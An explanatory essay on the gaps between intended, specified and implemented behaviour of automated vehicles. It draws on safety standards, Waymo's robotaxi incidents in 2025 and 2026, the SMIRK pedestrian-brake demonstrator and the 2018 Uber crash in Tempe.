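# Specifying intended behaviour for automated vehicles in open urban environments

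## Intended, specified and implemented behaviour

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for part or all of a trip without human supervision. Cameras, radar and laser scanners register the surroundings, software interprets the scene and chooses what to do, and actuators steer, brake and accelerate. Engineers build the vehicle to a specification, which is a set of written requirements on what it shall do and under which conditions. Passengers, pedestrians, regulators, the manufacturer and other stakeholders want more than the specification contains. They want the vehicle to drive safely, lawfully and sensibly wherever it meets other road users, and most of them would struggle to write down what "sensibly" covers.

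*Intended behaviour* is what people want the vehicle to do, including anything they have not written down. *Specified behaviour* is what the written requirements demand under stated conditions. *Implemented behaviour* is what the finished vehicle does on the road.

### A car at a red light

Suppose the requirement is "the vehicle shall stop at the line while the signal shows red". At one junction the signals are stuck on red, and a police officer waves the car through, but the car stops and stays at the line. This is the specified behaviour but not the intended behaviour, because in most countries an officer's directions override the light, and everyone at the junction wants the car to move.

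In another case, the officer is absent and low sun shines into the camera. The software fails to register the red light, and the car drives across the junction. The requirement is correct this time, but the implemented behaviour differs from the specified behaviour.

The two errors need different repairs and different tests. An engineer who checks each car against its requirement will fail the one that ran the red light but pass the one that ignored the officer. The errors can also cancel each other out. If the camera misses a red light just as an officer waves the car through, the car drives on as intended, and the test drive counts as a success even though both the requirement and the camera are defective.

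*Towards a comprehensive framework for AD safety assurance* (Galbas, 2021), a presentation on a German research project for urban automated driving, draws the same distinction as a triangle of required, specified and real behaviour. A specification gap lies between required and specified behaviour, an implementation gap between specified and real behaviour, and a validation gap between required and real behaviour. Comparing the car with its specification cannot catch the mistake about the officer. Someone has to compare the car, or the written requirement, with what people want, and much of that is not written down. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) describe this in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* as the difference between "what has been stated and what was actually meant". They point out that developers can verify a system thoroughly against its specification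 and still find that it fails its purpose, because the specification rests on assumptions that may not hold.

The same problem arises in software engineering. The paper *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) separates stakeholders' intent, recorded requirements and the implementation, and gives four ways requirements can come to differ from intent: omission, ambiguity, conflict and change. All four can happen at the red light. The requirements may omit the officer. "Stop at the line" is ambiguous where the paint has worn away. Stopping may conflict with clearing the lane for an ambulance, and the law may change to let drivers turn right on red.

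The word "intended" can be confusing in this literature. Poddey and colleagues reserve it for what developers have explicitly expressed, and call the unspoken expectation the "aimed" purpose. They take this usage from the industry's safety standards. One of these, ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), defines intended functionality as "specified functionality" and adds that the intended behaviour might not match what the driver expects. Under that definition, intended and specified functionality could never differ. Asking whether a specification is good therefore requires a wider sense of "intended" that includes unwritten expectations.

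### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

The importance of the specification depends on what a human still does in the vehicle. SAE International, an engineering association, and ISO grade driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full) in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (SAE J3016, 2021). The scale splits driving into moving the vehicle, watching and responding to the surroundings, and the *fallback*, which is the response when something fails or the vehicle reaches the edge of the conditions it can handle. ISO's table, shown here for Levels 2 to 5, lists who does each part.

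| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches and responds | Performs the fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who stays ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 2, the driver's role includes watching the road throughout. A driver who looks at a phone instead still has that role, because the levels are defined by the roles designers intend, not by how people perform them. Strictly, the term *automated driving system* applies only from Level 3 upwards, to hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task, even if only under stated conditions.

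A Level 3 system does not require the user to watch the road, but the user must be ready to take over. When a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams meets a crash scene it cannot handle, it issues a request to take over and can keep driving for at least several seconds while the user gets ready. A Level 4 system must manage the fallback alone. After a serious failure, a Level 4 vehicle in a geofenced city centre might switch on its hazard flashers, pull over to the shoulder, park and summon help. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over when there is a clear shoulder, but a system that can do this only sometimes remains at Level 3. The main changes in the 2021 revision included clearer language on Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

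In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) described two strands of development, Level 3 vehicles on motorways and Level 4 vehicles in cities. They judged the technical and safety problems to be far greater for the city vehicles, even though these travel much more slowly.

The limit in the table's last column is the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which developers have designed a system to function, such as certain streets, daylight, dry weather or a top speed. A vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip tries to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state. Depending on the failure and the place, that may mean halting in the lane, moving out of traffic first, or returning to a depot. Operators of driverless fleets may also provide *remote assistance*, in which a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information or advice while the vehicle still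 does its own driving. For example, an assistant might study the camera images and confirm that the officer is waving the car through. The vehicle still needs requirements for what to do with that advice because it is still doing the driving.

### What a behaviour specification contains

Engineers often write behaviour requirements in terms of scenarios and manoeuvres. A *scene* is a snapshot of the road, the weather, the signs and everyone present. A *scenario* is a sequence of scenes, together with the actions and events that lead from one to the next. A *manoeuvre* groups all the vehicle paths that serve one purpose. Braking gently from far off and braking hard at the last moment are different paths, but both belong to the manoeuvre of stopping at the line.

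*An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) defines a behaviour specification as "a consistent set of requirements that specify maneuver options" which the vehicle may perform under specified conditions. The definition refers to options because more than one manoeuvre may be acceptable in a scene, and an evaluator has to be able to compare them.

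Most of the work is in stating conditions and keeping the specification consistent. In the running example, a vehicle approaches a pedestrian crossing while someone is about to cross. The obvious requirement is to stop, but developers must also state what makes the place a crossing, which in Germany means blue signs and road markings, and decide what the vehicle should do if the pedestrian steps out beside the markings. They might reasonably assume that an adult will wait there, though a child may believe they have right of way. Passengers could want the vehicle to stop only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians could want it to slow down early. To keep the specification consistent, whoever writes it has to settle that disagreement for each scenario, and so makes a decision on other people's behalf.

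A repaired specification would need at least two entries for the red light. The car must stop if no officer is present, and proceed with care if an officer is waving it through. Further entries would have to cover an officer who is waving at the next lane and a man in a yellow vest who is not an officer.

### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

Carmakers had a safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, before they had one for behaviour. It concerns *functional safety*, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, whether the malfunction is a broken component or a software bug. The standard rests on the assumption that the function would be safe if everything worked as specified.

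ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which concerns harm that can arise without a malfunction. The standard attributes such harm to two sources. An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. For example, developers might leave an uncommon road sign out of the specification, so the system cannot process it. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit of technical capability, such as a short perception range. Either insufficiency causes harm only when the vehicle meets a *triggering condition*, a specific circumstance in a scenario that sets off the hazardous behaviour.

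The car at the red light can fall under either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. If it misses the signal because a connector in the camera has corroded, ISO 26262 applies. If the camera works properly but low sun exceeds what it can resolve, ISO 21448 applies, because the car has a performance insufficiency and the sun is the triggering condition. The missing rule about police officers is a gap in the specification, and it counts as an insufficiency under ISO 21448 if it contributes to danger, for example if the stationary car causes a rear-end collision. If the car only annoys the officer, neither standard applies. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy both standards with a vehicle that still does not behave as people want.

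*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes a more dangerous omission. In a hypothetical case, a vehicle passes a row of parked cars on an inner-city street while a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The vehicle keeps to its lane at a speed that leaves too little time to brake. No component has failed, but the developers never specified that the street contains hidden areas where people may be standing. The omission exists whether the engineers program the vehicle with rules or train it on data. If they train it, the omission carries over into the training set, which then needs its own requirement to include labelled hidden areas.

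When Burton and colleagues wrote, the SOTIF work still concentrated on driver assistance. The full standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers every level of driving automation, and ISO listed it for revision in October 2025. Under it, developers must look for insufficiencies in the specified behaviour of their vehicle. But as Salem and colleagues observe, the standard does not define how developers should specify behaviour or explain how to find insufficiencies in a behaviour specification. A reviewer can spot a missing requirement only by comparing the specification with something else, and if the developers never recorded their assumptions, there is little to compare it with.

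Later work has only partly filled this gap. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a taxonomy of automated driving behaviour, reports finding no metric in the published literature for how much of a behaviour specification a set of test scenarios covers. It also reports finding no formal specification of how a vehicle should switch from one set of behaviours to another, as it must when it leaves a motorway and enters a town.

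### The semantic gap

Burton and colleagues call the officer's problem the *semantic gap*, meaning the gap between intended and specified functionality. It arises when the things people want from a system, many of them implicit or ambiguous, are more varied than what its specification explicitly states. The camera blinded by the sun is not an example of this gap. They regard the gap as both a design-phase risk and a continuing problem, since developers have to keep amending the specification after seeing how vehicles perform on the road.

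They grant that any complex system has this problem to some extent. Engineers have long had remedies for it, from the systematic review of requirements to representative field tests. What they argue is that autonomy makes the job far harder, for three reasons. Applied to a driverless vehicle in a city, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can list, at design time, all the conditions the vehicle will meet, because the streets are too complex at any one moment and keep changing.
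2. The system that has to meet the requirements is itself hard to predict, because it combines many sensors with complex and partly learned software, and its picture of the surroundings is incomplete.
3. No driver remains to settle the cases that nobody listed, so the specification has to cover interpretation and judgement that people used to supply at the wheel.
4. Therefore some specified behaviour will depart from what people intended.

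Burton and colleagues present the three reasons side by side as "root causes" rather than as steps in an argument, but the reasons play different roles. The specification is incomplete because it is impossible to list all conditions. This incompleteness matters because no driver is there to compensate for it, as a person does every day for the gaps in a Level 2 car's specification. Each reason needs to be tested separately against the evidence. Even if all three hold, the conclusion is modest, since it leaves open how often specified behaviour goes wrong and how badly.

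The unpredictability of the system is the hardest factor to relate to the semantic gap, because it seems to affect a different gap, the one between specified and implemented behaviour. Burton and colleagues connect it to the semantic gap through machine learning. Developers who cannot write down what they want might hope to avoid specifying it by having the vehicle learn it from data. They would then have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour meets their intent, without a full written statement of that intent to check it against.

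## Why the conditions on an urban road cannot all be listed

Burton and colleagues start their argument from the premise that nobody can list all the conditions on an urban road in advance. People defend this premise with three claims, which they often confuse. The first is that there are too many combinations of conditions to check. The second is that developers do not know about some of the conditions that matter. The third is that streets keep changing after the vehicle goes into service, partly because people adapt to automated vehicles. Each claim could be true without the others, and each calls for a different remedy.

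### Combinations, unknowns and change

Suppose developers describe a junction by ten conditions, such as the light, the road surface and the number of pedestrians, and allow five values for each. That gives nearly ten million (5¹⁰) combinations. With twenty conditions there are about 95 trillion. Ahiad (2019), in *Automated driving*, slides from the car-parts supplier Valeo, calls this a "combinatorial explosion" and warns that some risk remains even after billions of miles of driving. Testers therefore have to pick a sample. Some reproduce the statistics of real traffic, while others search for extreme situations likely to reveal defects. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes this large body of work as fragmented, with no unified approach to validation.

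The number of combinations is mainly a problem for testing, because a single requirement can cover many of them. "Stop at the line while the signal shows red" applies in any weather and with any number of pedestrians. If developers knew every condition that mattered and how it mattered, a short specification might cover all ten million cases, although checking that the vehicle complies would still be laborious.

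Unknown conditions are a bigger problem, because they affect what goes into the specification. In the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), Simon Burton counts as unknown both situations that nobody can predict and phenomena that nobody suspects of influencing the vehicle. Developers can overlook even a familiar phenomenon, because its relevance depends on how the vehicle works. Poddey and colleagues give the example of metal structures, which may matter to a vehicle with radar, and heat radiation, which may not matter unless the vehicle has a sensor that heat can disturb. Developers therefore cannot finish the list before they choose the design, and they must revisit it if they add a new sensor. The same difficulty weakens statistical arguments from test drives. To claim that a million test miles represent a city, developers must already know in which respects the miles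 should resemble the city.

Even a list that was complete on launch day would go out of date. Burton and colleagues expected new modes of inner-city transport and changes in how people behave around automated vehicles. There is now some anecdotal evidence of new behaviour that nobody had a reason to list before there were empty robotaxis. Police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty robotaxi to make it call for support, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company.

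More computing power helps with combinations but does little about the other two problems. Nolte and colleagues argue that careful analysis can reduce uncertainty about the open world but never eliminate it. Developers therefore have to keep monitoring vehicles in the field and, in severe cases, should be willing to ground the fleet until they have fixed the problem.

### Consistent but incomplete

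A small specification for the red-light junction might have two conditions. The signal is red, green or dark, and a police officer is either absent or waving the car on, which gives six cases. A program can check all six and confirm that no case requires the car both to stop and to go, which proves that the specification is consistent. It can also confirm that at least one requirement applies in each case. For larger specifications, engineers use logical proofs instead of checking each case.

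An automated check of a specification cannot find a situation that the specification has no way of describing, such as a police officer waving at traffic in the next lane. To judge whether the specification is complete, developers have to compare it with the street itself, because there is no full list of street conditions for a program to check it against. A catch-all such as "in any other case, stop and ask for help" guarantees an instruction for every case, but stopping may not be what people would want in the cases nobody thought of.

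Poddey and colleagues illustrate the problem by imagining an omniscient observer who could sort every possible combination of purpose, context and built system into valid and invalid. If the observer wrote down the boundary between the two, developers could validate a vehicle by checking it against that boundary. But no such observer exists, and the boundary would be too intricate for anyone to manage.

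Poddey and colleagues' main contribution is to explain how incompleteness arises. Developers turn a product idea into a finished vehicle in many steps. They write the idea down as requirements, break these into requirements on components, restate some of them in a testable form and finally write code. Poddey and colleagues call each step a *deduction*, in a loose sense that includes generalising from observations. Each step produces a simpler description that matches the previous one only under certain assumptions, many of them unstated. If an assumption fails, the result no longer does what the earlier description called for. This difference is the *deductive gap*. In a shorter paper, *Formalisation and algorithmic approach to the automated driving validation problem*, the same group calls it the root cause of the validation problem. They use "semantic gap" more narrowly than Burton and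 colleagues, for the part of the deductive gap that arises when people derive something from a description in words.

On this account, later steps cannot make up for an early omission, because each step works only from the result of the one before. If the requirements for a junction leave out police officers, good programming will not put them back. Developers have to return to the step where they left the officers out. Testing may not reveal the omission either. The people who write the tests usually share the simplified picture behind the requirements, so the vehicle passes. Poddey and colleagues call this a *misleading argument* and consider it much worse than missing evidence.

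One proposed remedy is to use *assumption monitors*. Developers write down each assumption and set up a check, separate from the design model, to test whether it still holds. A good monitor detects small deviations before anyone is harmed. But developers cannot monitor an assumption they have not noticed, so harm may be the first sign that it has failed.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo already had a rule for dark signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles treat them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and then take turns. A vehicle may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

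According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, traffic signals began to fail at about noon, and for several hours its vehicles had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal. Answers slowed, and because the vehicles wait until they get one, some stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

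Between noon and 11 pm, 829 vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, and over 96% of these ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a county transportation agency's account of a public hearing in March 2026, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure is probably a count of stops, since only 829 vehicles were in the area.

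The effects were still serious. People had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. At least three vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency personnel once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

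At a single dark junction, the rule is sensible because asking for confirmation usually takes little time and may prevent a crash. But the rule relies on an assistant answering promptly, which depends on how many other vehicles are asking. At the hearing Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of assistants to vehicles, so the following figures are invented. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, waits are short. If 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach an assistant, although each junction looks the same to the vehicle as it does when waits are short.

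The rule for one junction does not suit a whole city. A scenario usually describes one vehicle and its surroundings, which do not include the length of the queue at the company's assistance centre. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that such a jam may be hard to clear if the system treats each vehicle as independent. Congestion also grew so bad that police had to direct traffic at some junctions, where drivers should then not simply take turns as they would at a four-way stop.

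Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. This is compatible with a gap in the specification. By Waymo's account, the vehicles that waited for an answer did what their designers had specified. The lack of a plan for a citywide outage was a management matter if the specification covers only the vehicle, but a missing requirement if it covers the whole service, including the assistants.

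The case is fairly weak evidence that conditions *cannot* all be listed. Waymo knew that signals fail, and its rule had worked in smaller outages. Smith calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable. Somebody could have written down "a third of the city goes dark at once", but either nobody did or nobody worked out what would follow. The case is better evidence that the environment changes, because the fleet had grown large enough to become one of the conditions each vehicle had to deal with. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks in its early deployment, and after the outage it said it was refining them to match its current scale.

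Waymo's repairs fit the deductive gap well. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. This makes it an assumption monitor, although Waymo installed it only after the assumption had failed. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out so that vehicles there do not need to contact an assistant at dark signals, as its director of product management explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

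The new rule also rests on assumptions, for instance that a vehicle in a marked region can do without the second opinion. An earthquake would test other assumptions. In *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), a report on the outage, Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also bring down wireless networks, and Smith points out that vehicles could not then receive any remote assistance.

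### General rules instead of a list

Human drivers manage without a list of every condition. They follow general rules, such as driving slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see, and these cover endless cases. Such rules solve the problem of combinations, but they work less well for conditions that nobody foresaw, because a general rule usually covers those either by using vague terms or by leaving its exceptions unstated.

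The rule "overtake only when it is safe" covers every case, but an engineer has to turn "safe" into distances, speeds and probabilities. Poddey and colleagues observe that people state expectations abstractly because they cannot identify all the relevant settings, and that the same statement can mean quite different things in different settings.

A more precise version might be "the vehicle may pass a slower vehicle if the next lane is clear and it can stay within the speed limit". In November 2026, a Waymo vehicle tried to pass California Highway Patrol units on Interstate 280 while they were creating a traffic break, deliberately slowing all the traffic behind them (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The cause may have been something else, such as a perception error, but a vehicle that followed the rule perfectly could have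 done the same. Most drivers would know to stay behind the patrol cars, which the rule does not mention. Adding "unless the police are holding traffic back" deals with this case, but developers then have to specify how to tell a patrol car that is holding traffic back from one that is just driving slowly.

Vague rules are still useful because they give developers an aim, and a court can apply them to a particular case afterwards. But someone has to interpret them for each kind of case, and for a driverless vehicle much of that interpretation has to happen before the trip.

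### Smaller domains, widened step by step

A more practical objection is that developers need not design for the whole city. They can restrict the operational design domain by map, road type, weather and speed until they understand the conditions inside it, and widen it as they gather evidence. Burton recommended this in 2020, and robotaxi companies work this way.

The restricted areas are now large. Waymo's Los Angeles service covered 210 square miles before an expansion in early November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Newer services start smaller. UA.News' *Waymo to add nearly 250 square miles to robotaxi service areas* gives about 60 square miles for Nashville at its opening in April and about 50 for San Diego in September. The nearly 250 square miles being added are spread over five metropolitan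 areas, and Waymo did not give a figure for each. The company operates in 15 US metropolitan areas and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

Several kinds of exclusion apply within or around these areas:

- **Places.** Passengers in Los Angeles cannot ride to or from the international airport. In this case the obstacle is at least partly access to the airport, and not necessarily any difficulty with the driving.
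- **Roads.** California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, and the company then paused freeway driving in its other markets too. It continues to serve surface streets, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports.
- **Weather.** Waymo stopped its whole San Francisco service on 23 November ahead of heavy rain and king tides, which are exceptionally high tides, according to St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, describes the pause as indefinite.
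- **Events.** San Francisco keeps robotaxis away from large events with geofences, according to GSMinfo.

One drawback of restrictions is that they narrow the semantic gap partly by giving up some of what people wanted the vehicle to do. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions reduce the intended function. Without freeways, some rides may take longer or cost more, and a service that stops for storms is unavailable when many people would particularly like a ride.

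Someone or something must also recognise the edge of the domain, which is easy for a line on a map but harder for weather. Burton warned that too many restrictions can add causes of failure, because a vehicle restricted to certain light, for example, has to measure the light continuously. Water on a road is harder still, since the vehicle has to judge whether a wet street is passable. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that on 18 November several robotaxis held up traffic because they could not navigate flooded streets, and Waymo paused the service. Five days later, people decided on a pause in advance, based on a forecast. This is safer, but it stops service on dry streets as well as flooded ones.

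Surprises also happen well inside the boundary. The power cut happened in a city where Waymo had offered driverless rides since 2022. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo vehicles in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic on 4 July 2026, and that over the holiday one drove over a lit firework and caught fire. The mayor then asked California for standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 News, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Fireworks are expected on the Fourth of July, which again suggests that developers can miss conditions anyone could have listed.

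These incidents do not show that gradual widening makes the roads more dangerous overall. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo has recorded fewer crashes per million miles each year since 2023. In Los Angeles County, about 80% of the crashes reported in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious one. A service can evidently work well on most trips even if its specification is incomplete.

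The incidents make it unclear how developers can tell that they have enough evidence to widen the domain. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides after vehicles drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, which in effect revised their specification or its implementation. It returned to the freeways in July. In November three of its vehicles entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the DMV noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action.

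## How sensing and decision-making complicate the specification

Even with a complete list of street conditions, a vehicle would still have to recognise them and respond, and the system that does this is itself complex and hard to predict. Burton and colleagues describe a highly automated car as a chain of four stages: sensing, understanding, decision and action. The requirement "do not hit pedestrians" applies to the whole chain, so engineers have to turn it into requirements on each stage, many of which depend on the design they have chosen.

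### From one requirement to many numbers

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out this breakdown for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake built as a research demonstrator and run only in simulation. SMIRK assists a driver, so it is much simpler than an automated driving system, but a driverless car needs the same kinds of requirement. The simulation covers a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

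The starting requirement is that the vehicle brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This means it must not fail to brake for a pedestrian it is about to hit, or make an emergency stop for a traffic cone. The developers derive a longer list of requirements from this one.

| Stage | What developers must specify | SMIRK's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Range | Recognise pedestrians up to 80 m away |
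| Sensing and understanding | Delay | Process at least 10 images a second |
| Understanding | Missed detections | Miss at most 7% within 50 m |
| Understanding | Position | Locate the pedestrian to within 50 cm |
| Decision | Prediction | Assume that car and pedestrian keep their speed and direction |
| Decision | Threshold for acting | Check for a pedestrian when a collision is under 4 seconds away |
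| Action | Braking force | Always brake at full power |

These numbers depend on one another. At 70 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, so a range of 80 metres is just enough for a stationary pedestrian. At 100 km/h the same four-second threshold would require a range of 111 metres, and developers might have to change the camera. The prediction in the table works because SMIRK's simulated pedestrians walk in straight lines at constant speed, whereas real pedestrians stop, turn back or start to run.

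Software that stays within the permitted error rate could still fail SMIRK's second requirement on missed detections, which is that in 99% of sequences of five images, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. If the software misses 7% of the time, independently from image to image, it could meet the first requirement but would stay within one miss in only about 96% of sequences. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a dark coat that blends into the background in one image will probably do so in the next.

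An error rate per image does not show how often the car will be dangerous, because that also depends on how often it meets obstacles. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the example of a car that must recognise one obstacle a minute in a city. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, it fails 0.06 times an hour, or about once every 17 hours. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, the same software fails once every thousand hours. Any error rate required of the software therefore depends on an assumption about the traffic.

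SMIRK's developers took the four-second threshold from an earlier design and checked it against braking distances. They took their 93% accuracy target from an example in a guidance document and then tested it in simulation. Neither number came from a decision about how many collisions would be acceptable. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats deriving requirements for a learned component from the whole system's safety objectives as a gap that still needs work.

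The threshold for acting also depends on who can correct a mistake. SMIRK's hazard analysis rates a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, since the driver can still brake, but unnecessary emergency braking as almost uncontrollable. These ratings favour a high threshold for braking. A driverless car has no driver to brake when the system misses a pedestrian, so developers cannot simply copy that threshold.

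### Why "pedestrian" has no complete definition

All these requirements assume that developers can define a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) tries to do this using logical conditions. A *sufficient* condition identifies things that almost certainly are pedestrians, such as a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. This condition does not cover a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm or anyone whose head is hidden behind something. A *necessary* condition rules out things that almost certainly are not pedestrians, such as objects eight feet tall or more, but many shorter objects are not pedestrians either.

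Adding conditions to a definition of "pedestrian" leaves fewer cases undecided, but the words those conditions use, such as "leg" and "torso", then need definitions too, and the camera supplies only pixels. This is called the *grounding problem*. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that recognition of this kind may be "inherently unspecifiable", because rules only partly capture human categories, and examples have to supply the rest. It recommends that in such cases the safety standard require a partial specification where possible, instead of a complete one.

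In machine learning, developers label images that contain pedestrians, and a training procedure adjusts the software until its answers mostly match the labels. The images therefore partly specify what the software should detect, and they have gaps of their own. SMIRK's images come from eight simulated figures, in which all the children are boys and all the road workers are men. Its written requirements cover only upright people, so they exclude someone who has fallen in the road, although nobody asking for a car that does not hit pedestrians would have meant to do so.

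Machine learning thus moves the difficulty from writing the requirement to showing that the car meets it, as Burton and colleagues warned. In their hypothetical example, software assigns an 83% probability to a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it assigns 26% to a pedestrian and 67% to a road sign. A car that reacts only when the probability of a pedestrian is above 50% would react to the first frame but not the second. Developers can make the car wait until several frames agree, but at ten frames a second, waiting for two more takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 70 km/h travels nearly four metres.

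Developers can test recognition software without defining a pedestrian by requiring that its output stay the same when the image shifts by one pixel or when snow is added. Formally, *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*), where *I* is the image, *F* the recognition software and *g* the change. Such a test could expose the drop from 83% to 26%, but not software that consistently fails to recognise wheelchair users.

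Statistics can partly help with the rest. The white paper applies a classical bound on how much worse a trained model may do on new data than on its training data. For a model of moderate size and a margin of one in 100,000, the bound requires about 10¹⁵ training examples, which is impractical. Testing the finished model on new images takes far fewer. If it classifies 300,000 independent images without error, developers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 100,000. But both calculations assume that the images come from the same distribution as those the car will encounter on the road, and developers cannot be sure of that in an open environment.

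### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. The vehicle was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driving seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the recorded data to reconstruct how the software classified her.

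| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
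| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It assumed that an object labelled "other" was stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would probably travel along it, so it did not predict that she would cross the road.

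The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for another second. Uber had specified this delay, called *action suppression*, because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber had not provided for hard braking merely to soften an impact, so the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually in such cases.

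Removing the pause alone would not have achieved much. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but it could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second. At that rate, the first second of braking takes about 6 mph off a car's speed. Uber later raised the limit on the rate of increase to 20 m/s² per second, which takes off about 13 mph in the same time. A requirement for smooth braking can therefore affect how hard a car hits someone, as well as how comfortable the ride is.

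The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone, and an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The NTSB also faulted Uber's risk assessment and its oversight of operators. The software defects remain important for vehicles without an operator, where nothing else would prevent a resulting collision.

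The system reported no sensor or system failure, so the crash does not look like a malfunction of the kind ISO 26262 covers. Under ISO 21448, the changing labels were a performance insufficiency, because the software was supposed to recognise pedestrians and failed to, though a woman walking beside a bicycle also does not fit neatly into a scheme that separates pedestrians from cyclists.

Most of the other faults were insufficiencies of specification, because the software did what its designers had specified. They had not allowed for a pedestrian to have the goal of crossing anywhere other than at a marked crossing. They had also specified that the software would discard an object's history when its label changed, apply the one-second pause, and not brake hard when a collision was unavoidable.

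The faults made one another worse. If the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted her path from her observed movement, despite the missing provision. The changing labels might also have mattered less if it had kept the record of her earlier positions. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through revised software, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have braked more than four seconds before it. This was the company's own simulation of a crash it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual cases.

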